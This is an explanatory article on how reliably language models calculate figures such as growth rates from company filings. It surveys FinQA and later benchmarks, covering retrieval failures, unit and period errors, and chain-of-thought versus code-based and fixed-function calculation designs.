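# How reliably language models calculate from financial reports, and how to test them

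## From a question about a filing to a computed answer

Financial question answering means using software to answer questions from a company's published accounts. Some answers, such as last year's total revenue, are stated in the document and only need to be found. Others have to be calculated, such as the revenue growth rate or the share of a credit line that the company has drawn. Analysts and finance teams now put both kinds of question to large language models. These programs, trained on very large amounts of text, can read a document and reply in prose or computer code.

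When the answer needs calculating, the model usually picks out the figures, writes a short program and has a computer run it. The arithmetic is then exact, but the answer can still be wrong because the program may use the wrong figure or formula.

### What a filing contains

A filing is a report that a company publishes under securities rules. Most US public companies file an annual report, the Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a shorter report, the Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of the year. SEC rules fix the order of topics in the 10-K, and *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, by the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, explains the form item by item.

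Anyone doing a calculation will spend most of their time in two of those items. Item 8 contains the audited financial statements (the income statement, balance sheet, statement of cash flows and statement of stockholders' equity) and notes that explain the numbers. Item 7, "Management's Discussion and Analysis", is the managers' own account of the year, written in prose that includes figures. The same quantity can therefore appear in a sentence, rounded to the nearest tenth of a billion dollars, and in a table, in millions.

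A company may also report the same measure in two versions. US companies must prepare their statements under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), but they may also present adjusted "non-GAAP" figures if they show how these differ from the nearest GAAP equivalent. Someone who asks for "operating profit" may not have decided which version they want.

A company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify that its 10-K is accurate and complete, and the law forbids materially misleading statements in it. The SEC reviews filings but does not guarantee their accuracy. The officers' certification does not cover a growth rate that a language model calculates from the filing, however carefully the company prepared the underlying numbers.

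### Who asks, and what a wrong number can cost

In a survey by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US public company auditors, 68% of institutional investors reported moderate or extensive use of AI in their research, and 41% used it regularly on the filings themselves (*How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process*, 2026). Extracting financial metrics was among the main uses, but only a third of respondents said they mostly or completely trusted the output. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, noted in its 2026 oversight report that summarizing documents and extracting information from them was the leading use of generative AI among its members. Calculating a ratio starts with extracting the figures, so even firms that never ask a model for a ratio may be computing ratios from figures it extracted.

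In 2024, a typo in an earnings announcement sent shares of the ride-hailing company Lyft up as much as 67% in after-hours trading, CBS News reported in *Typo in Lyft earnings sends shares aloft nearly 70%*. Lyft had said it expected its profit margin to widen by 500 basis points, or five percentage points, when the correct figure was 50 basis points. The chief financial officer corrected the figure on a call with analysts less than an hour later. A person made this mistake without any AI involved, and it came to light quickly because the number was so surprising that the analysts on the call turned to it immediately.

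A less surprising wrong number can go unnoticed for much longer. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012, and in its own report the bank partly blamed a spreadsheet. According to Treasury & Risk (2013), a formula error in the spreadsheet had lowered the calculated Value at Risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might plausibly lose over a given period. In a silent error like this one, the calculation runs without failing and the wrong result looks plausible.

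It is hard to say how many silent errors AI tools now produce in finance, because silent errors are the ones that go unnoticed. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports on a survey that Macabacus, which sells productivity software to finance teams, ran among its own users, 87% of whom use AI daily or weekly for financial models and client presentations. In the survey, 62% believed that an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of those, 46% chose the description "probably, but no one noticed". These figures reflect beliefs about errors of every sort, and nobody counted the errors themselves. Still, the survey suggests that many people in finance do not expect their own review to catch everything.

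### The stages, on one example

Suppose a company's managers write, in their discussion of the year's results, that revenue in 2024 was $1.5 billion. A table on the same page lists 2025 revenue as 1,650, under the heading "in millions of dollars". An analyst asks how fast revenue grew.

The model first has to find the evidence, here one sentence and one table row out of the entire filing. It then has to extract the figures, 1.5 and 1,650, and keep hold of the year and the unit that belong to each. Next it needs a formula. Growth is the change divided by the starting value, but neither the question nor the filing spells that out, and the model has to supply it from general knowledge of finance. Only now can it write the calculation program, the sequence of operations or the code that a computer will execute. In the notation that Chen, Chen and colleagues introduced in *FINQA* (2021), the program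 has three steps:

```
multiply(1.5, 1000)    result #0 = 1,500
subtract(1650, #0)     result #1 = 150
divide(#1, #0)         result #2 = 0.10
```

#0 stands for the result of the first step and #1 for the result of the second, so later steps can use earlier results. The computer runs the program and returns 0.10. Finally, the tool must format this as 10% for the analyst. If it only adds a percent sign, it will report growth of 0.1%.

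If the model leaves out the conversion to millions, it subtracts 1.5 from 1,650, divides by 1.5 and reports growth of 109,900%. This is a scale error, a mistake in the units, and anyone would notice it. If the model converts correctly but divides by the 2025 figure, it reports growth of 9.1%. The computer reports no error, and 9.1% is an ordinary growth rate, so an analyst would have no particular reason to check it. An analyst who used that rate to forecast 2026 revenue would get $1,800 million instead of $1,815 million.

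Scale errors are not always as easy to spot as the one above. In one failure that Chen and colleagues published, the question asked for a revolving credit facility of $945.5 million as a percentage of a senior credit facility of $1.4 billion. The right program converts 1.4 billion to 1,400 million and divides, which gives 67.5%. Their system produced the thousand needed for the conversion but lost the 1.4, so it divided 945.5 by 1,000 and got 94.55%, which would look just as plausible in a report. Another question asked what Kellogg's "underlying" operating profit would be in 2014 if it kept growing at the 2013 rate. Profit had risen from $2,014 million to $2,098 million, so the answer is about $2,185.5 million. The system divided 2,098 by itself instead of by 2,014, which gave a growth factor of one and a forecast of $2,098 million.

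How the model does the arithmetic is a separate choice. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out "a series of intermediate reasoning steps" in words before it answers. The arithmetic is in words too, and the model produces "1,650 minus 1,500 is 150" the same way it produces any other sentence. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposes program-of-thought as a remedy for miscalculation. The model writes its reasoning as code, and an interpreter, the software that executes the code, does the arithmetic. This matters for company accounts because models that do arithmetic in words are especially prone to errors with large numbers.

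The interpreter cannot correct wrong values or faulty logic in the code it receives. The inventors of program-of-thought examined 198 of the method's wrong answers to numerical questions from TAT-QA, another collection of questions on the tables and text of financial reports. In 47% of them, the model had put the wrong values into the program. In 33% the values were right but the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all. The model was Codex, an early code-writing system from OpenAI, so these proportions may not hold for current tools. But current tools can make the same two kinds of error, since they also have to choose the values and the formula before the code runs.

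### FinQA, the test that set the pattern

The notation in the example comes from FinQA, a collection of questions released in 2021 by Chen and colleagues. Earlier tests of numerical reasoning relied mostly on Wikipedia and seldom required more than one step of calculation. Chen and colleagues wanted questions that a financial analyst might ask about documents companies had published.

They started from the 1999 to 2019 reports of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. To keep the task manageable, they used only pages with at most one table and excluded tables with more than 20 rows or complicated nested layouts, which left 12,719 pages. They then hired eleven US-based finance professionals, including certified accountants and business school graduates, through the freelancing site UpWork at about $2 a question. The professionals could write up to two questions for a page,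 or skip it if nothing seemed worth asking. For each question, they wrote a reference program of at most five steps, using ten permitted operations that amount to basic arithmetic and simple table totals, and marked the sentences and table rows that held the necessary information. About eight weeks of work produced 8,281 questions on 2,789 pages.

One of them concerns stock options at Garmin, which makes navigation devices. A table lists the average fair value of an option as $20.01 in 2006 and $9.48 in 2005. The text gives the total fair value of the shares that vested, or became the employees' to keep, as $9,413 in 2006 and $8,249 in 2005. The question is how the number of vested shares changed. The program divides each year's total by that year's value per option, which gives roughly 470 and 870, and subtracts to find a fall of about 400. The sentence with the totals doesn't state their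 unit, so a reader has to check elsewhere in the report whether the fall is 400 shares or 400,000.

Questions like this one and the invented revenue example need both the table and the text. They make up only 14% of FinQA. The table alone is enough for 62% of the questions, and the text alone for 23%.

Each question comes with its evidence, program and answer, so a tester can often see at which stage a model went wrong. The usual headline score, execution accuracy, measures only the share of questions on which the executed program returns the reference answer. A program that reaches the right number by luck counts in full, so the group also scored program accuracy, which compares the model's program with the reference program.

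To measure human accuracy, Chen and colleagues hired two more finance professionals and gave them 200 questions sampled from the collection. Their execution accuracy was 92.25% and 90.06%, an average of 91.16%. The group also gave questions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, without requiring any background in finance. These workers averaged 50.68%, and two workers given the same question agreed only about 60% of the time. They had the right page and the same list of operations to choose from, so most of the forty-point gap is presumably due to differences in knowing what the terms mean and which calculation a question calls for.

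The expert figure has since become a natural benchmark for models, but it is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. It comes from two people and 200 questions, so chance alone could shift either person's score by about four points in each direction. Some of the professionals' apparent errors may also be mistakes in the reference answers. The group's best system, built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, scored 61.24% in the paper's results tables (the introduction gives 65.05%), above the crowd and far below the experts.

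Other researchers have reused FinQA's questions in new settings. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026), which introduces a new set of questions on banks' financial statements, lists several of the resulting datasets. ConvFinQA turns the task into a conversation in which questions follow from one another. T²-RAGBench rewrites questions from FinQA and two related collections so that each makes sense without its page, and a system has to find the right document first. DocFinQA pairs 7,437 of the original questions with the complete filings they came from. The material for each question averages about 123,000 words in DocFinQA, compared with 688 tokens (words and word fragments) in FinQA.

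## Finding the right figures in the filing

Each FinQA question comes with the relevant page, but analysts usually ask about an entire filing, or several, so the software has to find the right page before it can calculate anything. To test this kind of search, Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, collected 4,999 corporate annual reports, which averaged 138 pages and about 126,000 tokens. Revenue alone can appear on a summary page, in the income statement, in the managers' discussion and in a table for each division, and these figures may not match.

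### How the software searches

The usual approach is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software splits the filing into passages, picks the few that look most relevant to the question and gives the model only those. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) uses a deliberately simple version, which cuts each annual report into passages of 1,000 tokens, with an overlap of 200 tokens between neighbors. An embedding model turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The language model then gets only the five passages closest to the question.

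An older way to rank passages is to count the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this word matching with embeddings on SEC filings. When a question followed one company over several years, word matching found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, against 74.7% for embeddings, presumably because "2023" is a distinctive word but adds little to a passage's overall meaning. When a question compared companies, embeddings found passages on several of the companies in 23.8% of cases, against 10.4% for word matching, since two companies rarely describe the same thing in the same words. Blending the two rankings equally did not help, because they had almost no passages in common.

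Splitting a filing into sections is also difficult. The system in *FinVeriQA* (2026) cuts each 10-K at its Item headings, but every heading appears twice, once in the table of contents and once in the body. For Nvidia, the first version returned 40 characters instead of the risk factors section. Choosing the heading with the most text after it recovered 114,916 characters.

That system takes numbers from XBRL tags, the machine-readable labels that companies attach to figures in their filings, rather than from the text. A tag identifies the accounting concept, the period and the unit, which resolves most of the ambiguity of a number on its own. But not every figure has its own tag. European rules, for example, require individual tags mainly in the primary statements, while a note may have a single tag for a whole block of text.

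Tables need separate treatment because a language model reads text as one long sequence. Chen and colleagues used templates to turn each row of a FinQA table into sentences such as "the risk-free interest rate of 2006 is 5%", which kept each number with its label and year. Newer systems often give the model the table in a markup format, and the model must match each number to its headings. If the filing is a PDF, software must first reconstruct the table from the page. In a study by Moslonka and colleagues, fifteen people checked about 1,150 reconstructed tables and graded 81.5% as correctly aligned. The digits were almost always right, but the layout of complex tables was sometimes wrong, which can put a correct number under the wrong heading.

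### How a wrong figure gets in

Financial tables print several periods side by side, so the wrong year is often one column away. Jiang and colleagues published a case in which a model was asked how the geographic split of a company's revenue had changed. The right figures were 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023. The model found both but swapped the years, so it reported a rise instead of a fall. Quarterly reports add another chance of error, since a third-quarter 10-Q gives three-month and nine-month results in neighboring columns.

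A figure can also belong to one segment, or division, instead of the whole company. Suppose the company in the earlier revenue example has a division whose sales rose from $400 million to $480 million. A table in the division's subsection labels this row "Revenue". A model that uses this table reports growth of 20%, but the company's total revenue grew by 10%.

People make this mistake too. Spörer had two annotators independently answer 46 questions from the same reports, then examined their disagreements. Questions about segments were the hardest, and both annotators and models were prone to confuse a division's figures with the company's, particularly when the table was in a subsection on a single division. Companies also divide their business in several ways at once, by product, region or type of customer. Only 2 of 20 models gave the reference answer when asked for the segments of the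 consumer goods company Unilever in 2021. That answer listed five areas for strategic growth, which the other models tended to confuse with the three divisions on which Unilever formally reports. An accountant might well agree with those models, so the question may be part of the problem.

Restatements are a less obvious source of error. A company sometimes revises a published figure because it found an error or changed an accounting method. Suppose it first reported 2024 revenue of $1,500 million, then restated it a year later as $1,440 million. If 2025 revenue was $1,650 million, growth was 10% from the original figure and 14.6% from the restated one. The restated figure is normally the right base for a growth rate because it makes the two years comparable, but someone asking what investors knew in early 2025 needs the original. A search across both years' filings can return either number,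 with the same label and the same year. A test's reference answers can also mix the two, and Moslonka and colleagues warn that theirs may contain restatements.

Scale errors often start with a unit that the document states only once. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) analyzes a book-length Indian document, most of it tables, that gives some amounts in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees). The unit appears in a header such as "(Rs. in lakh)" and applies to everything below it until the next header. Half of the figures were at least 13 lines below their header, and one was 143 lines below. If the passage given to the model leaves out the header, the model has no reliable way to determine whether an amount is in lakh or crore, a hundredfold difference. Document-conversion software can also lose the unit, and *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of such software, lists "scale lost" as an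 error type.

A table that continues onto a second page can lose its column headings in the same way. The first page might have the headings "2025" and "2024", while the second has only a row such as "Net cash from financing (310) (275)". A search for "financing" finds the second page, which doesn't show which year each number belongs to. Spörer found that cash-flow questions often failed because a keyword search turned up half of a table without its header or a footnote from the previous page. Overlapping passages help only when the heading falls within the overlap.

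*Show Your Work* (2026) tested ten small open models on questions about SEC filings and required them to quote their evidence. Of their 944 confident wrong answers, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column, and 13% were the wrong item. An automatic check that the quotation appears in the filing misses the scale and period errors, because the quotation is genuine.

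### What FinQA showed in 2021

Chen and colleagues used the evidence marked for each FinQA question to measure how much the search contributed to their system's errors. A retriever scored every sentence and table row on the page, about 24 sentences and six rows on average, and passed the three best to a second model, which wrote the calculation program. Those three contained 89.66% of the facts needed. Passing on five would have raised this to 93.63%, but longer inputs made the second model less accurate.

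When the group supplied the correct facts instead of the retrieved ones, the system's execution accuracy rose from 61.24% to 70.00%. Perfect retrieval would therefore have fixed just under a quarter of the failures. The group also read 50 failures and attributed about 15% of them to the retriever, a somewhat lower share, though the sample was small.

The model answered the other 30% of questions incorrectly even though the program writer had exactly the evidence it needed. These errors arose after the search, when the model interpreted the facts or wrote the program.

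Accuracy also depended on where the evidence was. The system correctly answered 67.38% of the questions that needed only the table, 54.86% of those that needed only the text and 43.80% of those that needed both. To combine the two, a model has to match a phrase in the text with the row label for a related quantity, and often has to put them in the same units. But these questions also always need at least two facts, and probably longer calculations, so mixing formats may not explain the whole drop.

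The retriever still helped. When the group gave the full page to Longformer, a model built for long inputs, execution accuracy was only 21.90%. A retriever paired with a RoBERTa model, also in its "base" size, reached 56.10%. The group attributed the gap to the longer input, which contains more numbers to confuse the program writer.

These results come from 2021 models that searched a single page for a few lines, so they don't measure how many errors models make when they search a whole filing.

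### Searching whole filings

Jiang and colleagues created a much harder search task. Their collection has 2,472 filings by 43 companies from 2020 to 2025, split into 15,311 passages. Of its 7,500 questions, a third concern a single section of one filing, a third compare companies and a third follow one company over several years. A language model drafted the questions, two models screened them and people reviewed those that passed. The group tested 17 models with the correct passages supplied, then tested four of them on a sample of 500 questions of each type, supplying five retrieved passages instead.

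| Type of question | Human expert | Best model, correct passages | Best model, retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One section of one filing | 92.4% | 57.5% | 26.2% |
| Several companies | 82.7% | 43.6% | 10.8% |
| One company over several years | 85.9% | 43.5% | 18.8% |

The 57.5% came from Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, which scored only 10.8% on the same type of question with retrieved passages. GPT-5 has the best score in every other cell. Where it had the correct passages, it also had web search switched on. Partly correct answers counted as failures, but the fall from one column to the next is too large for that to explain. Many of the questions ask about strategy or risk and involve no calculation, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

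The search did worst on questions that compare companies. It found none of the needed passages for 75.44% of these questions, and for 57.6% it missed at least one of the companies altogether. A model with evidence on only one company can easily fill the gap with the wrong material. In one published case, a model credited the water company Cadiz with another company's improvement in liquidity and mixed 2021 figures into an analysis of 2020.

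Repeated wording in filings makes the right figures harder to find. Companies reuse much of their wording from year to year, and different companies use nearly the same legal language. *FinSAgent* (Chi, Tai and colleagues, 2026) points out that ranking by similarity gives such passages high scores even when they are useless as evidence for the company in question.

Spörer found that results also depended on the search when each question was about a single report. Spörer asked 20 models six standard questions about each of 495 annual reports from around the world, giving every model the same five retrieved passages. The questions covered revenue, revenue growth, cash flows, key financial metrics, segments and legal form, so most of them tested finding and reading more than calculating. The models averaged 12.0% on the 575 questions for which the passages were insufficient and 77.9% on the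 rest, or about 65% overall. Retrieval accounted for 48.9% of all failures, a much larger share than in FinQA, where the system already had the right page.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy at 88.4%, compared with 82.8% for the human annotators. The comparison favors the model because its score excludes questions on which the search failed, while the annotators had to find the evidence themselves.

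Some reports were too hard for nearly every model. Only 2 of the 20 models gave the right revenue growth for the Indian lender Bajaj Finance, whose report spreads its results over several tables that use different conventions for the financial year. Six models made up a plausible-looking growth rate.

### Misreading the right passage

A model may pick out only some of the relevant evidence in the text it is given. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2025 annual reports from 90 companies, 30 each in English, French and Greek. Each model was shown short excerpts from companies in all three languages. In one task, the researchers highlighted certain figures and asked which of four accounting concepts they shared. In another, they named the concept and asked for every matching figure in the same excerpts, on average about eight out of 41.

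The eight strongest models named the concept correctly 97.3% to 99.4% of the time. But in 26.6% to 41.9% of the groups of excerpts where they did so, they missed at least one matching figure. The figures they selected were mostly right. The 41.9% needs a caveat because it is from Qwen3.8-27B, which gave no valid answer to about a third of the selection questions, mostly after using up its output allowance. Qwen3.5-122B did not have this problem and still missed figures in 26.6% of the groups.

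An omission like this matters most when the answer needs a comparison. Qian and colleagues give the example of a French report with revenue of €280 million for the current year and €250 million for the year before. A model that returns only the €280 million has found a correct figure, but calculating growth requires both.

Accuracy also varies with the kind of figure. The small models in *Show Your Work* were right 79.2% of the time on current-period figures in the main statements, but only 46.0% on segment figures and 41.4% on numbers in prose. *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis* (Nair and Shraga, 2026) found a similar pattern in passages from 10-Ks. It counted an extraction as correct only if the model correctly gave the value, the fiscal year and whether the figure covered the whole company. It scored models by F1, which penalizes both missed and false figures. The best model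 scored 83.33% on cash, which usually sits in a balance sheet table, and the best score on credit facilities was 42.11%. Companies tend to describe credit facilities in dense legal paragraphs, where the amount is surrounded by interest margins, fees and options to borrow more.

Telling a model what to ignore did not always help. When Nair and Shraga added exclusions to the instructions for short-term debt, the smallest model extracted fewer false figures but missed many more real ones, and its score fell from 40.29% to 31.08%. The study used only 47 to 100 passages for each item, labeled by one person, and the models date from 2024.

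### Reading the whole filing at once

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at one time. Some windows now exceed a million tokens, so an entire 10-K fits easily. Giving the model the complete filing removes part of the problem, because there is no search that could miss the right page and no splitting that could separate a figure from its header.

Moslonka and colleagues gave four open models whole annual reports and asked for one figure at a time. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, found 91.4% of the figures. When the models had to extract all 31 tracked figures at once, Qwen3.6-27B fell to 77.2%, and Ministral-3-14B fell from 87.9% to 41.4%. The group also tested page search on the same reports. The best method's top five pages included only 37% of the relevant pages, although one good page is often enough.

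Models did not always apply the unit, even when it was in view. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B got the scale wrong so consistently that it scored 15.0% when asked for a single figure. It scored 65.5% on the 31-figure task, where a stricter output format suppressed the error.

Direct comparisons with retrieval give mixed results. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), two small models answering questions about a set of PDFs were right 73.1% of the time when given whole documents and 65.4% of the time with retrieval. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compares ranked text with a roughly equal amount of randomly sampled text. Retrieval was highly competitive, but its advantage depended heavily on the model.

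Chi and colleagues compared reading the full document with retrieval on 10-Ks, using questions that mostly need only one filing. An unnamed leading long-context model read the full document and answered 64 of 143 questions (44.8%) completely correctly. It averaged 2.98 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.21 for simple retrieval and 3.32 for the group's own, more elaborate search system. The ranking is only suggestive, because the group developed that system with a company, SimpleWay.AI, and the long-context model may not have been the one that powered the other systems.

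Longer windows have therefore not removed the problem, because a model that can see the whole filing still has to choose between years, segments and versions of the same number, and has more of them to choose from. *FinMMDocR* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) tested models on page images of financial documents that averaged 51 pages. It examined 100 failures of the most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and found that 78 involved failing to locate or extract information correctly and 5 involved a calculation slip (a failure could have several causes). Today's best models probably make fewer such errors, since most of these tests used older or smaller ones. But some ordinary requests exceed even a window of a million tokens. Comparing five companies over three years means reading 15 reports, or about 1.9 million tokens at the average length in LEDGER.

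## Writing and running the calculation

A model that has the right figures still has to choose a formula, apply it and return a number. The simplest tools leave all of this to the model, while the strictest only let it fill in the inputs of a formula that a programmer has already written.

### Four designs

The company in the earlier example had revenue of $1,500 million in 2024 and $1,650 million in 2025, and the question is how fast its revenue grew.

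In a direct answer, the model goes straight from the page and the question to "10%". This removes no errors and leaves no written steps, so when the answer is wrong, a reader can't tell from it whether the figures, the formula or the arithmetic was at fault.

Chain-of-thought prompting breaks the calculation into easier steps and shows the reader which figures and formula the model used. But the model still does the arithmetic itself, and the chance of an error grows with each step. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen and colleagues point out that if a model has a 90% chance of getting each addition right, it will get a chain of 50 additions right less than 1% of the time.

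With program-of-thought, the model answers the same question with a short program:

```
revenue_2024 = 1500
revenue_2025 = 1650
growth = (revenue_2025 - revenue_2024) / revenue_2024
```

Running the calculation as code removes only the arithmetic slips, and the code itself may not run. In *FinMMR* (2025), a test that combines text with images, only 10.90% of one weak model's programs ran on the hardest questions. A crash is easier to notice than a subtotal that the model worked out in words and typed into its program, because the interpreter accepts that number like any other. *FinMMR* found that two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, still wrote long passages of reasoning before they produced any code.

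The fourth design is a fixed calculation engine. A programmer writes and tests a function such as `growth(earlier, later)` in advance, and the model can only choose the function and supply 1,500 and 1,650. The model can't write code that crashes, and it can't divide by the wrong year's revenue unless it swaps the inputs. It can still choose the wrong function or pass in the wrong figure. The engine also can't answer a question that needs a function nobody has written.

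### What code gains over words

Program-of-thought brought large early gains on FinQA. Chen and colleagues gave Codex the same questions in three ways, and its accuracy was 25.6% with direct answers, 40.4% with chain-of-thought and 64.5% with program-of-thought. They accepted answers within 0.1% of the key because the model could not calculate precisely, which favored chain-of-thought. Generating 40 chains of thought per question and taking the most common answer raised chain-of-thought accuracy only to 44.4%.

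Exact arithmetic was probably the main reason, but not the only one. When the group replaced meaningful variable names such as `revenue_2024` with single letters, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 61.6%. When the model had to write the whole calculation as one equation, accuracy fell to 58.9%. Writing out named steps therefore also helps a model plan the calculation. But even writing a single equation was far more accurate than reasoning in words.

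Later models do better when they work through the calculation in words, so most of them have less to gain from writing and running it as code. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, tested 13 models on 2,238 finance questions graded by difficulty, and accepted only answers within 0.2% of the answer key. Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026), in *VerifiQuant*, used 250 of the medium and hard questions from *FinanceReasoning*.

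| Model | Questions | Chain-of-thought | Program-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | FinQA | 40.4% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4 | FinQA | 58.2% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | Tang and colleagues, hard | 65.6% | 83.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | Tang and colleagues, hard | 81.1% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Tang and colleagues, hard | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ko and colleagues, medium and hard | 77.6% | 91.2% |

The gain was smallest for o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The gain almost disappeared on easy questions, where GPT-4o improved by 1.3 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.6. QwQ-32B, an open model, lost 8.6 points on easy questions when it had to write code.

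*FinVeriQA* tested arithmetic on its own by giving models short financial calculations, such as margins and percentage changes, and asking for the number alone. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got 29 of 100 right. For the change from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion, it gave a rise of 6.83%, when the correct answer is a fall of 9.44%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no code, got 49 of 50 right. The study also reports 100% for Python, but Python produced the reference answers, so that score was guaranteed.

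*TPS-CalcBench* (2026), which tests models on engineering calculations about heat shields for hypersonic vehicles, similarly found that a calculator added only 2.1 points to GPT-5.2's score and 2.7 to a Claude Sonnet model's. It did not change which formulas they chose. When a strong current model gets a growth rate wrong, a division error is therefore probably not the cause. Code is still worth using because it takes little effort and leaves a calculation that a reviewer can rerun.

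### FINDER: better inputs and better examples

If the interpreter calculates exactly, improvements have to come from what goes into the program. In *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025) present FINDER, a system that aims to improve both the facts and the worked examples a model sees before it writes code.

FINDER's retriever is FLAN-T5 Large, a small language model trained on FinQA's marked evidence. It reads the question and the page and writes out whichever facts the question needs, rather than scoring every line and keeping a fixed number of them. Because the model can invent facts, FINDER replaces each one it writes with the most similar sentence on the page.

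Each worked example gives GPT-4 a question, its facts and a finished program to imitate. The original program-of-thought method used a small fixed set of examples. Khatuya and colleagues grouped the training questions by meaning into 50 clusters, such as questions about growth rates or amortization, and kept the most typical question from each. They then trained a selector by trial and error, with a reward of +1 when the examples it chose led to a right answer and −1 when they did not. FINDER did best with four examples and the highest-ranked one placed last, next to the new question.

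FINDER scored 75.32% on FinQA, against 71.07% for the best earlier system, APOLLO. With a fixed set of examples it scored 71.84%, and with APOLLO's retriever 72.97%. Replacing GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5 lowered the score less than either of these changes, to 73.06%. How much FINDER improves on ordinary program-of-thought is less certain. Program-of-thought with GPT-4 scored 74.0% in its inventors' tests but only 69.38% when Khatuya and colleagues reran it, so FINDER's advantage is either little more than one point or about six.

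One published case shows why a short list of facts can help. The task was to express a term loan of 3,500 as a percentage of the company's debt maturities after 2016. FINDER's program added 150, 175 and 2,756 and divided 3,500 by the total, which gives the correct 113.6%. When GPT-4 received all the facts on the page, it also added 2,014 and got 68.7%. The 2,014 was probably a long dash, which accounts often print for a nil amount. The dash's Unicode code is 2014, and a faulty conversion can leave that code behind as a number. The wrong answer is also more believable, since most readers would question a share above 100%.

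Khatuya and colleagues reviewed 100 of FINDER's errors. They attributed 9% to retrieval and 7% to a wrong or ambiguous question or answer key, and classed the rest as errors of logic. In one of these, the task was to find the variation between two lease obligations listed in a table, $148 million for 2011 and $124 million for 2012. The program subtracted the 2011 figure from the 2012 figure and returned −24, which was marked wrong because the answer key had 24.

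The program used the right figures and operation. It returned −24, with the sign showing that the obligations fell, while the key had only the size of the change, 24. "Variation" can mean either, and many analysts would prefer −24. A second case concerned the gap between a statutory tax rate of 35.0% and an effective rate of 13.7%. The program returned 21.3, which is correct in percentage points, while the key had 0.213. Some of the group's logic errors are therefore disagreements about how to express an answer, but the review doesn't show how many.

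Comparing this with the review of Codex's errors on TAT-QA, where wrong values were the largest group, doesn't show that finding figures is now nearly solved, because the two reviews sort errors differently. Khatuya and colleagues counted a retrieval error only when the retriever missed a fact, so a program that used the wrong one of several retrieved facts would presumably count as a logic error.

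### Extracting first, computing second

In ordinary program-of-thought, the model reads the document and writes the code in one pass. *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these steps in a method called Financial-PoT. The model first reads the financial statements and writes a list of named values, with amounts such as "10 billion" converted to plain numbers, and a description of each formula. It then writes code using only those values and descriptions. If the code crashes or returns an empty result, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to three times.

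The group tested this on 95 annual reports from 19 Chinese makers of baijiu, a grain spirit. The models had to calculate or look up 14 standard indicators from six financial statements per report. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averaged 45.6% accuracy with direct answers, 59.7% with chain-of-thought and 67.3% with Financial-PoT. Accuracy improved most on formulas with an extra step. For the quick ratio, which subtracts inventory from current assets before dividing by current liabilities, it rose from 49.5% when the model worked in words to 81.1% with Financial-PoT.

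Some results got worse with code. Qwen3-235B fell from 60.0% to 52.6% on net margin. The smaller Qwen3-32B read operating cash flow directly from the statement correctly 92.6% of the time when it answered in words, but only 68.4% of the time when it used code. On the quick ratio, where Qwen had gained most, gpt-oss-120B fell from 55.8% to 40.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest sending simple lookups to plain text and harder calculations to code. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) describes a system with this kind of router, and attributes 38.8% of its base system's errors to miscalculation.

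The results also don't show that separating the phases caused the gain, because the group compared its method with direct answers and chain-of-thought but not with ordinary program-of-thought. Using code might account for the whole gain.

Qwen3-235B calculated inventory days, the average time that goods stay in stock, correctly in only 3.2% of reports, even with code. It scored 67.4% on receivable days, the average time that customers take to pay. Both formulas divide 365 by the ratio of a yearly flow to an average balance, so the arithmetic can't explain the 64-point gap, although Zhao and colleagues call inventory days "hyper-complex". Either the model took the wrong lines from the statements or the reference answers use a different definition of cost or inventory.

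### How exact is a fixed engine?

*CIFQA* (Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena, 2026) uses prewritten Python functions instead of having the language model write programs. The model classifies the query, extracts details such as the amount and the dates, and plans the calculation. The functions then look up the interest rate, count the days, compound the interest and apply tax rules. The model's only remaining task is to put the result into a sentence.

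The test used fixed deposits, which are savings accounts that pay a set rate for a set term, rather than company filings. Of 126 queries, 101 needed a calculation, and an answer had to be within one rupee of the reference to count as correct. With Llama-Scout-17B, an open model, the system scored 95.54% on those 101. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.3 received the formulas and rate tables in a single prompt and answered directly, scoring 83.66%, 70.30% and 45.05%. None of these three was told to write and run its own program, so the test compares fixed engines with direct answers, not with program-of-thought.

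Parekh and colleagues say their approach eliminates "arithmetic hallucinations" and ensures exact correctness. This is right in the narrow sense that a correct function returns the correct interest whenever it gets the correct inputs. But wrong inputs also produce an exact result. If an analyst asks about the whole company but the function gets the sales of the growing division from the previous section, `growth(400, 480)` still returns exactly 20%.

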